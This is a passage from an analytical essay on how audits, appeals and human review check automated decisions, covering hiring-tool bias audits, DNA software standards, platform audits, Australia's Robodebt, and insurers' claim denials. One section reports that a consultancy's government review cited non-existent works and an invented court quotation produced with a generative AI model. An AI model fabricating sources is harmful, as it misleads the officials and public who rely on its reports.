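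A hiring tool might select 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, while the group of another 50 applicants is unknown. The most successful group has a selection rate of 50%.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Selected | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 45 | 100 | 45% | 0.90 |
| All in this group, all rejected | 45 | 150 | 30% | 0.60 |
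| 15 in this group, all rejected | 45 | 115 | 39% | 0.78 |
| All in this group, all selected | 95 | 150 | 63% | 1.27 |

The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27, although the published figure of 0.90 looks safe. It would fall below 0.8 if just 13 of the 50 were rejected applicants from this group. At 1.27, this group would have the highest selection rate, and the group that previously had the highest rate would have a ratio of 0.79.

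Both extremes are unlikely, because the unknown applicants surely come from several groups. Across the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the most pessimistic assumption. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. An auditor could publish the range next to the ratio with almost no extra work, but the law doesn't require it.

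### A standard for DNA software

Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. An analyst enters data from the crime-scene sample, a suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software returns a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA results are if the suspect contributed with how probable they are if the suspect did not. A jury decides the case, but the software's figure may be a large part of the evidence. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, claimed in March 2025 that laboratories had used it in over 690,000 cases worldwide.

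Each American laboratory has to test the software before using it in real cases. The laboratory can mix DNA from known people and count the software's errors. This is a better test than anything in Local Law 144 because it compares the software's results with the correct answers. The test should also show the software's limits. If the software often goes wrong on mixtures from five people, for example, the laboratory should not use it on such mixtures. Courts excluded the software's results in *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston* because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory's tests had established.

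In 2020 a standards body of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these tests. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared it with five laboratory reports on STRmix, which total over 280 pages. They concluded that a reader could interpret all five reports as meeting the standard's requirements, although the reports missed its aims. One aim was for laboratories to set boundaries on the use of the software where it had failed, and none of the five reports did so.

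Requirement 4.1.3 shows how the wording allows this. Laboratories must test samples that represent the range of real cases they intend to analyse, but the standard doesn't require them to state that range, and none of the five did. A reader has nothing to compare the test samples with. Jin and colleagues accepted even a general statement that the software was "fit for its intended purpose in the lab". The omission matters because some real samples are much harder than others. Relatives share more of their DNA, so a mixture from two brothers is more likely to implicate an innocent person. Laboratories often receive such mixtures, but only the Colorado and Maryland reports described samples designed to test them.

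Under Requirement 4.1.4, laboratories must evaluate the information that users enter. The analyst's estimate of the number of contributors is especially important, because a wrong estimate can change the result. But the standard treats user input and the software's accuracy as separate topics, so a laboratory can discuss analysts' estimates separately and measure accuracy with the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in a real case. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories used the true number, so their accuracy tests left out errors caused by wrong estimates. In a New York City report that used analysts' own estimates, the analysts had underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several of the software's false negatives occurred in such mixtures.

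The New York laboratory argued that a trained analyst would notice when the software's output looked wrong and would run it again, but it did not test whether analysts do this. The claim is worth testing because the students in Skitka's flying task often missed events that their automated aid had failed to announce.

These five reports do not show that laboratories wrote documents to satisfy ASB 018. Three of them date from before the standard existed, and only Maryland's, from 2024, claims to comply with it. The older reports suggest that a laboratory could meet the new wording without changing anything. Jin and colleagues also note that none of the three laboratories added an updated report to the public repository after 2020, which they take as a sign that the standard did not change existing practice. This is weak evidence, because a laboratory might have done new tests without uploading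 them.

Jin and colleagues chose the most lenient reading whenever the wording was ambiguous, so a strict inspector might have failed some of these reports. Their sample is also small. The repository held five reports, but the researchers would expect about 100 to exist, since 91 American laboratories are said to use STRmix. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, which gives them inside knowledge of the tests and may make them more critical than most.

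Judges who rely on these reports may not read them so closely. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the software's results. If a laboratory can comply without setting any limits, a judge who knows only that it complied learns little about whether the software is reliable for the sample in the case.

Lam and colleagues, cited by Jin and colleagues, argue that auditors who have worked under Local Law 144 want requirements that they can verify and that lead to a clear yes or no. Such requirements need not encourage box-ticking if they make organizations measure errors. ASB 018 could require laboratories to state the largest number of contributors they will accept, to test a minimum number of mixtures of that size using analysts' own estimates, and to stop using the software where errors exceed a stated rate. An inspector could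 easily check each of these, and a laboratory would have to learn something about its errors to pass.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. Much of what their software does is make small decisions about people, such as which video to recommend or which advertisement to show. There is usually no correct video to recommend, so an auditor can't calculate an error rate for recommendations in general. But some of the rules do give a clear answer for each decision. For example, a platform may not show a child advertisements based on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of her personal data.

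*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which were published in late 2024. It focused on rules about profiling children, using sensitive data to target advertisements, and explaining and controlling recommendations.

The auditors worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard that grew out of financial auditing. It gives them five ways to collect evidence: inspecting documents, settings and samples of code; watching staff carry out a procedure; questioning managers; asking outside parties for confirmation; and repeating a procedure themselves to see whether it works as the company describes. Repeating a procedure can reveal wrong results as well as missing records, so these audits can check more than paperwork. But their purpose is to check whether the company has suitable controls and whether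 those controls operate on the day of the test.

That makes sense for accounting. If a company requires two signatures on every large payment, and the auditor finds that the rule works in March, it will probably still work in April. But a recommendation system responds to what each user does, so a test in March may be a poor guide to what a different user sees in April. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research in which session length or test account settings changed the conclusions.

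They found that auditors assessed the same obligations very differently on different platforms, and assessed AI systems in little technical depth. Part of the reason is that the European Commission's rules for these audits require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no threshold for how much is enough. Platforms and auditors must also interpret for themselves phrases in the Act such as "plain and intelligible language". Two honest auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about similar software.

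An audit that checks only whether explanations are clear can pass false ones, such as the benefits agency's letters. TikTok's explanations would pass too. Solarova and colleagues cite a study that used TikTok accounts which had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos shown to those accounts, TikTok's explanation was "You commented on similar videos". The researchers found the errors by comparing the explanations with what the accounts had done.

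Critics also worry about the auditors' independence. The Act requires it, but an auditor may still depend for its income on the company it audits, as the auditors in Gujarat did before the experiment. Some auditors relied heavily on the platforms' self-reported data. However, the reports go to the European Commission, which can take enforcement action over the problems they reveal. Local Law 144 has no equivalent, since employers only have to post their results on their own websites.

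Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add tests with simulated users, such as accounts that behave like children's, and to record what the platform shows them. They advocate a method as well as describe current practice, and they accept that very detailed rules could become too rigid for platforms that differ and change quickly. For the rule on advertisements to children, however, such a test would come much closer to checking the decisions than interviewing a manager would.

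### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares decisions made with and without an audit, so they can show at most that an audit described the software poorly. The audit could still have improved the software, if a vendor fixed a biased tool before an auditor saw it, or done harm by taking money away from testing. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether Local Law 144 is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

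The published audits cannot fill the gap, because the law did not require employers to publish such figures before July 2023. Even comparing one year with the next is difficult. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 and could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and without a version number it was hard to tell whether a tool had changed. If a ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.85, the vendor may have improved the software, the employer may have attracted different applicants, or more people may have left the question about race blank.

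A better study would compare selection rates before and after the law took effect, for jobs inside and outside the city at the same companies. If the gap between groups narrowed only for the New York jobs, the law would be a plausible cause. Researchers may eventually also be able to compare employers under New York's law with employers under state laws elsewhere, if they can see records from all of them. The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that Illinois has banned employment uses of AI that have discriminatory effects since January 2026 and requires notice to employees. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027 but no bias audits.

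Such a study would measure differences between groups, not whether the decisions are correct. To judge correctness, researchers would need a standard such as later job performance, but rejected applicants have no record of performance in the job, just as refused borrowers have no record of repayment. DNA laboratories could test correctness more easily by running the same known mixtures under their procedures from before and after ASB 018 and counting the errors.

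The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those covered by Local Law 144, affect employees. The study could provide some of the missing evidence on hiring and promotion if those conducting it obtain records from employers that have not published audits as well as from those that have.

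## Appeals and human review of automated decisions

Unlike most audits, which start with a system, an appeal starts with one person who thinks a decision about her is wrong. She may have evidence that no auditor would think to ask for, but the reviewer's powers limit what she can achieve with it.

Suppose the benefits agency gave the fruit picker 28 days to send her payslips but refused her claim after ten. A judge reviewing only whether the agency followed a fair and lawful process would probably cancel the refusal and send the case back. The agency could then wait another 18 days, run the same software and refuse her again. Procedural review can correct a failure to give notice or hold a hearing, or a decision by an official with a personal interest in the case. A judge who can also rule on questions of law could hold that dividing yearly earnings by twelve breaches the regulation, which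 would help every claimant, but only if someone told the judge that the software does this.

In a merits appeal, by contrast, the tribunal can accept new evidence, disagree with the agency about the facts and replace the decision with its own. It could award the picker her support for March without knowing why the software's decision was wrong, but the software would go on dividing by twelve for everyone who didn't appeal.

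### Debts calculated from averages

Australia's Robodebt scheme made almost exactly this mistake with real claimants. People on certain benefits had to report their earnings for each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the yearly earnings employers had reported to the tax office. Glenn (2017) describes the online version in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. He was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. When the two sets of figures differed, the software sent the person a request to confirm or correct her income. If she didn't respond, or left gaps, it spread the tax office's total evenly over her period of employment and used the average as her income for each fortnight. It then issued a debt notice for the supposed overpayment, in many cases with a 10% recovery fee.

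A casual worker might earn $13,000 in six months of regular shifts, then get no shifts for six months and claim benefits. If she remains formally employed all year, the software averages her income to $500 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 on benefits when she truthfully reported no income. If $500 of income would reduce her fortnightly benefit by $200, she receives a bill for $2,600 and perhaps a $260 fee, although she owes nothing.

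The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that income averaging did not produce accurate results. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the inquiry, explains that many people on benefits don't have stable earnings. Students were an obvious example, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

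Before robodebt, officials investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies each year and could order employers to supply the missing details. Under the scheme, the department stopped asking employers and expected the software to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016–17. Recipients had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes from five or six years earlier. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the scheme took more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

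### What the Ombudsman examined

Glenn's investigation followed hundreds of complaints and went beyond procedure to examine whether the debts were accurate. He was satisfied that they were, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". In the notation of procedural regularity, he had confirmed that the department calculated d = f(x) properly, but not that x, the averaged income, matched what people had earned or that f matched the law.

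Glenn's report contains evidence that the difference mattered. In five of the complaints he described, officials recalculated the debt after the person supplied better information. The five debts fell from a total of $16,211 to $1,210, and two were reduced to zero. People with overstated debts are more likely to complain, so this doesn't show that most debts were wrong. But when Glenn asked, the department said it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high. He suggested that it test a sizeable sample, including people who had never replied to the first letter, which would have been an outcome audit.

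He also rejected the claim that the system had a 20% error rate. About 20% of the people contacted were found to owe nothing after they explained the discrepancy, much as under the old manual process. He was right that a letter asking for an explanation is not a mistaken debt. But the 20% figure doesn't measure accuracy either, because it leaves out people whose debts were calculated too high and people who owed nothing but never replied.

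Glenn concentrated on whether people could understand and use the system. He made eight recommendations, including clearer letters and more help for vulnerable people, and the department accepted them all. Two years later the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) checked whether the department had carried them out and reported "significant progress", although the department was still raising debts from averages.

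Glenn's 2017 report raised no concern about whether the law permitted averaging. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission found that this omission gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". It also criticised Glenn for not seeking outside legal advice. The department had paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements and resumed it after the report. It might have resumed the system anyway, but it could now cite an independent review.

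### How officials prepared for the review

Officials had also worked to keep the legal problem away from the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructs these weeks from emails and testimony. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2017, with the investigation under way, a department official asked for new advice on whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort". The lawyer recalled hearing that the department needed a legal justification. She replied in a short email that it was lawful, adding that she was advising in general terms, without details of the information used.

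The Ombudsman's office received both pieces of advice, with an explanation that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission found this explanation false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, but considered the admissible evidence too weak for a criminal prosecution.

In emails, one official at the Department of Human Services described the Ombudsman's draft outline as an opportunity to "effectively co-write the report". Another wanted to remove "problem areas", particularly "the sections on accuracy and fairness". Agencies commonly comment on drafts, and the second official believed that the outline relied on incorrect press reports. The final report kept a section on accuracy, so the emails show what the officials wanted but don't establish how far they succeeded.

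The officials produced a legal opinion for the file but did not change the method that needed a legal basis. This is unusually direct evidence of officials producing documents to satisfy a review. Because the case also involved deception, it is hard to say how the review would have gone if the department had cooperated honestly. If the Ombudsman had recalculated 200 debts from payslips, he would have depended much less on what officials told him.

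### Tribunal decisions that stayed private

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which decided cases on their merits. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022, and accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case in about 114 others. The tribunal therefore rejected or doubted the method in nearly four out of five of these decisions.

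In March 2017, a month before Glenn published his report, the law professor Terry Carney decided one of these cases as a tribunal member. He asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend and left two of the questions unanswered. Carney held that averaged income could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds to appeal.

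Carney's decision bound the department only in that one case. First-level decisions were also private, so other claimants and their lawyers could not cite Carney's. The department didn't mention it to the tribunal in later cases, although Kyrou says it should have, and went on averaging because some tribunal members still accepted the method. Accepting each defeat helped the department keep the method, because an appeal to the next level would usually have produced a published decision. In May 2018 an internal recommendation opposed one such appeal, partly because it would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena".

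Information about the decisions did not spread inside the department either. The New Daily reports that the official in charge of internal reviews, which produced 13,000 decisions a year, had never read Carney's decisions. The Royal Commission found that nobody had told the department's secretary about the adverse decisions, although the secretary had a legal duty to take relevant ones into account.

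Bateman and Powles (2021), in *Legal Audit of AI in the Public Sector*, gave the legal framework around Robodebt 8 points out of 24 for compliance with democratic standards, but rated people's ability to contest decisions as moderate, at 2 out of 4. That score seems fair for an appeals process that worked for many of the people who used it but did nothing for everyone else.

The government began to abandon averaging after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, warned in September 2019 that parts of the process broke the law. It later cancelled debts based on averages and repaid the money. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". According to a government summary in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *FOI 2024 026*, the Commission was also dismayed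 that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other checks had done so little to hinder the scheme.

Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would connect single cases to the system that produced them. It recommended publishing important first-level decisions, bringing them to senior officials' attention, and giving departments a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. It also proposed a body to audit the technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability of automated decisions. Correctness isn't on that list, though a technical audit could include it.

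Legislation for a new tribunal adopted the recommendation on publication. It also requires the tribunal's president to report systemic problems to ministers, and creates a senior panel whose guidance other members must consider. Kyrou, a judge explaining the reforms, was confident that together they would prevent another Robodebt, but he acknowledged that a department could still avoid a decision by the panel by settling the case.

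### A review with false references

Robodebt made Australian governments more cautious about automated penalties. In late 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the system that suspends or cancels payments to job seekers who miss obligations such as appointments. Deloitte reported defects in the software and found that the department could not always trace the system's rules to the legislation.

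The department published the review in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, and that Deloitte would refund part of its fee. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

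Anyone can check whether a cited book exists. The firm and its client still published the false references, and an outsider who knew the literature noticed them. A finished document is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked its contents, even when the document reviews whether a system can be trusted.

Deloitte's false references don't show whether its findings about the system were wrong or whether any job seeker deserved a penalty, and correct references wouldn't have shown this either. The Ombudsman's office provided better evidence in August 2025, when it reported that the system had cancelled 964 people's payments without the individual consideration that the law had required since 2022. Those cancellations were unlawful, but some of these people might have lost their payments anyway if an official had considered their circumstances.

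### Denials signed in seconds

American health insurers also combine software with human approval. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes a system that compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it. Company doctors could then sign denials for the mismatched claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total.

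Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the software only matched codes, that the process helped the company pay for common, inexpensive tests faster, and that nobody was denied care because the review took place after treatment. Matching two codes may need no medical judgement, in which case the denials could be correct however quickly a doctor signs them. But a doctor can't read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so her signature adds no evidence that the software was right.

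Medicare Advantage offers better evidence on correctness. Its private insurers cover mostly older Americans and receive a fixed payment for each member, which gives them a reason to refuse expensive care. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (2022) randomly sampled 250 refusals by 15 large insurers to authorise treatment in advance, all from one week of June 2019. Doctors and coding experts examined the files and concluded that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In a second sample, of refusals to pay for treatment already given, 18% of the refused claims met the rules for payment.

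Some insurers had applied conditions that Medicare doesn't impose, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others had asked for documents when the file already contained enough to justify the treatment. Many of the mistaken refusals to pay happened because staff overlooked a document or the insurer had set up its software wrongly. These experts did not work for the organisation whose decisions they were checking, unlike the attorneys who reviewed drafts at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

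### What an appeal rate can reveal

KFF, an American health policy organisation, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed about 11.5% of these refusals, and the insurers overturned about 81% of those they reconsidered, which looks far worse than 13%. The figures don't separate automated refusals from human ones.

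It would be a mistake to conclude that 81% of all refusals were wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials. People appeal 10% of them, and 80% of the appeals succeed. That makes 8,000 reversals and 2,000 denials that the insurer upholds. If a reversal marks an error and an upheld denial was correct, at least 8,000 denials were wrong. Nobody has re-examined the other 90,000. If u is the share of those that were wrong, the total number of wrong denials is

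8,000 + 90,000u

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,000 | 8% |
| 5% | 12,500 | 12.5% |
| 20% | 26,000 | 26% |
| 80% | 80,000 | 80% |
| 100% | 98,000 | 98% |

The same appeal record is therefore compatible with an error rate anywhere from 8% to 98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests a rate towards the lower end, but some of them are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. The real figures for 2024 give almost the same range, about 9% to 98%.

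Even the minimum depends on the assumption that every reversed denial was wrong. An insurer may overturn a denial because the doctor later sent a missing document, or because a small claim isn't worth disputing. If half of the 8,000 reversals happened for such reasons, the minimum would fall to 4%. Appeal bodies also make mistakes, and if some of the 2,000 upheld denials were wrong, the maximum would exceed 98%.

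A small outcome audit would narrow the range much more than another year of appeal statistics. If independent doctors examined 400 randomly chosen unappealed denials and found 40 of them wrong, u would be about 10%, give or take 3 percentage points. The overall error rate would then be about 17%, and almost certainly between 14% and 20%. The inspector general's 13% is more informative than the 81% for the same reason, although it comes from an older and much smaller set of cases.

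### Whether a human reviewer corrects the software

Legislators often require a person to review automated decisions. In *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, Koulu (2020) argues on theoretical grounds that this requirement appeals to lawmakers because it is easy to introduce and observe, but warns that it can become an "empty procedural shell". Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and compared what they require of reviewers with research on how people use automated tools. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty software. He wants agencies to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

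Laboratory work on automated aids supports part of this, but evidence from government is thinner. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) reviewed 35 systematic reviews and found surprisingly few that dealt with automation bias in public administration. They did find signs that some officials follow software selectively, when it confirms their suspicions, and that holding officials accountable reduces their reliance on it.

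In three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert, even when other evidence contradicted it. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person it concerned, but civil servants in a later experiment did not. The civil servants took part after a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made them more careful.

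Human review of risk scores had different results in two studies of real decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave staff at a child-protection hotline some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were more likely to override the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. Staff could compare the score with other information about the family. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that giving judges a risk assessment did not significantly improve their bail decisions. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges.

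Where software clearly outperforms people, Zerilli and colleagues would stop reviewers from changing its output. A reviewer can add more errors than she removes. Suppose an official overrides 50 of the benefits agency's 1,000 refusals, of which 200 are wrong. If she picks only wrong ones, 150 errors remain. If she picks at random, she will on average correct ten wrong refusals and turn 40 correct ones into mistaken approvals, leaving 230 errors. An auditor who counts overrides sees 50 in both cases. To know whether the reviewer helps, the auditor has to decide again some of the refusals she overrode and some she upheld.

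### When a human signature does not count

European judges have had to decide how much a human must contribute before a decision stops being automated. In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lose their protection. The lender could say that a person had decided, and the agency, which understood the score, would owe the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions.

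The ruling's test is how much the score influenced the refusal, regardless of whether a person signed it. A lender would therefore find it harder to escape the rule by rewording its policy than an employer would under New York's Local Law 144. But national courts still have to determine how strongly a lender relied on a score, which may be difficult when the lender approves or rejects applications for many reasons.

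In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach her result. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

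For the fruit picker, such an explanation could be that the agency would have paid her if its software had recorded no income for March. She would then know which figure to dispute and which payslip to send. But neither judgment requires anyone to check the scores of people who don't complain.

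## How organisations turn a legal duty into paperwork

The officials who obtained a legal opinion for the Robodebt file knew why they needed it. Sociologists describe a slower process that can turn a legal duty into paperwork without anyone deceiving anyone.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt policies and offices because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Having them makes an organisation look well run, which helps it attract money and approval. If a new policy gets in the way of daily work, managers can keep the policy and let staff carry on as before. Sociologists call this decoupling. For example, the benefits agency might appoint an algorithm ethics officer who writes a policy and chairs a meeting every three months, but who cannot see the code or stop a refusal letter. The agency could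 truthfully tell legislators that it had appointed her, even though the software still divided by twelve.

Michael Power, a British accounting professor, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why an auditor might not object. Auditors often can't directly judge specialised work such as teaching or medicine, so they check the organisation's own quality controls. Organisations then design those controls to be easy to check. At the benefits agency, the auditor would confirm that the ethics meetings took place. The book is mostly an argument with examples and doesn't measure whether services got worse.

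### From a vague duty to an expected form

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the fullest account of this process, based on American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, but doesn't tell them which policies to adopt. An employer who wants to obey, or to look obedient, has to guess what a court would accept. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended measures such as a written policy against discrimination, an equal opportunity office and a formal complaints procedure.

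Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, linked the spread of grievance procedures for non-union employees to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Employers were more susceptible to the pressure to adopt these procedures if they were large, were close to the public sector or had a separate personnel department. This fits the idea that they wanted to look legitimate, although large employers also have more complaints to handle.

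Once most respected employers have such a procedure, their lawyers can present it in court as a sign of fairness. If judges accept it, other employers learn that the procedure protects them, and more adopt it. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law is supposed to regulate end up deciding what counts as obeying it.

The people who write these policies may sincerely believe in them, and some policies work. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) cites a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, which found that the number of women and minority managers increased when plans set concrete hiring or promotion goals and held the employer accountable for them, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. A judge therefore can't tell from the existence of a policy whether it prevents discrimination.

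### What judges did with employers' policies

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested whether judges nevertheless treated such policies as proof. They sampled 1,024 opinions from 1965 to 1999, drawn from the roughly 51,000 federal opinions on employment discrimination in a legal database. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion and recorded how the judge had treated 45 types of policy, office and procedure.

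The students recorded "deference" when a judge used a policy as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the policy was any good. In the simplest cases the judge never raised the question. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court counted a dismissed employee's failure to use the hospital's grievance procedure against him, even though the personnel director had told him it would be useless. The court also accepted that the hospital had dismissed him as part of a reduction in staff, although he was the only person to lose his job.

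Judges could also call a policy adequate while describing facts that suggested otherwise. In *Lacy v. Ameritech* (1988), the employer had used a formal rating system to choose whom to dismiss, then changed the system and marked the plaintiff far too low on one criterion. The court treated this as irrelevant.

A few judges acknowledged that a policy was defective and relied on it anyway. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the company's harassment policy told employees to complain first to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser. The court ruled for the company and wrote that "any reasonable policy will do".

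The students recorded deference only when the judge had not examined the policy even minimally, so the count is probably too low. In the trial courts, deference occurred in 20 to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Employers also had more policies to cite, so the rise does not necessarily mean that judges had become less careful.

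Krieger and colleagues used the same sample to study who won. Their statistical model controls for the type of court, the legal claim, the year, the judge's politics and several characteristics of the plaintiff. The table applies their estimates to a plaintiff who would otherwise have a 50% chance of winning at least part of her case.

| How the judge treated one policy | Plaintiff's chance of winning something |
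|---|---|
| No policy considered | 50% |
| Accepted it without examination | 25% |
| Examined it and found it adequate | 23% |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | 99% |

An employer therefore gained almost as much from an unexamined policy as from one that had passed examination. In about 40 of every 100 opinions, judges accepted the policy without examining it. They found it adequate in 22 and inadequate in 20, so they rejected nearly half of the policies they examined. If the unexamined policies were just as bad, about 19 of the 40 would have failed. The true number is probably lower, because judges are more likely to examine a policy when the plaintiff has evidence against it.

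Judges may have decided for the employer first and then mentioned the policy to justify the result. Krieger and colleagues had only the written opinions, so they could not rule this out, but they found some evidence against it. The pattern also appeared when they compared opinions by the same judge. It was stronger among liberal judges, who are otherwise more favourable to employees. Each unexamined policy cut the plaintiff's odds of winning by about 80% before a fairly liberal judge and by about half before a fairly conservative one. The pattern also appeared when employers asked for judgment without a trial, when judges must not draw inferences in the employer's favour.

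Those checks don't account for weak claims. A plaintiff with little evidence of discrimination may also have little to say against her employer's policy, so the judge has nothing to examine and the employer wins, perhaps rightly. The model doesn't measure how strong each plaintiff's evidence was, and nobody knows in how many of these cases the employer had discriminated. The results are therefore good evidence of what judges accepted as proof, but not of how often the judges were wrong.

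In an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues (2013), which Krieger and colleagues cite, white and male participants read descriptions of invented organisations. They considered an organisation fairer to women and minorities when its description mentioned diversity programmes, even if other facts indicated that it had disadvantaged these groups. This makes it more plausible that policies influence the people who judge organisations.

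Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout and when the case depended on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motive. Both conditions are common in disputes over automated decisions. The fruit picker has little clout, and neither she nor a judge can see how the software calculated her income. Unlike a manager's motive, though, the calculation can be examined later, because an expert can run the same software again on the same data. A court that can order such a test has less need to rely on the agency's policies.

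### Privacy officers and the people who build software

Ari Ezra Waldman, an American law professor, applied Edelman's account to privacy law. In Bednarz and Zalnieriute's summary, he argues that companies leave compliance staff, lawyers, outside auditors, engineers, salespeople and others to interpret laws such as the GDPR, and that these people tend to favour efficiency and innovation. The companies produce checklists, training courses and new job titles, but do little to protect consumers or prevent data breaches. Lawmakers and judges then treat these measures as best practice.

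Waldman's evidence includes interviews with engineers, privacy lawyers and other technology company employees, which he used in *Industry Unbound* (2021) and earlier work. Engineers often thought of privacy as notifying users or encrypting data, and privacy specialists had little part in designing products. If the same is true of teams that build decision software, a company's compliance office could be conscientious and still have little influence on its products.

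Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had been more hopeful in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed chief privacy officers regarded as leaders in their field and found that some had real influence over their companies. Both accounts may be accurate. Leading privacy officers probably work at companies that take privacy unusually seriously, and they know what they have achieved at a senior level. Engineers may not know that a privacy officer rejected a worse version of a product before it reached them.

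Interviews can therefore show how a duty becomes a checklist, but not how common this is or what the company would have done without the checklist. To find that out, a researcher would have to compare products or decisions from companies with and without these offices.

Bednarz and Zalnieriute also cite 26 studies of the GDPR and American privacy laws, and write that none found a meaningful effect on people's privacy. These studies do measure results, but the laws contain more than procedural duties, so the studies don't isolate the effect of the paperwork. Protecting privacy is also different from making correct decisions, since a company can protect a claimant's data and still miscalculate her benefit.

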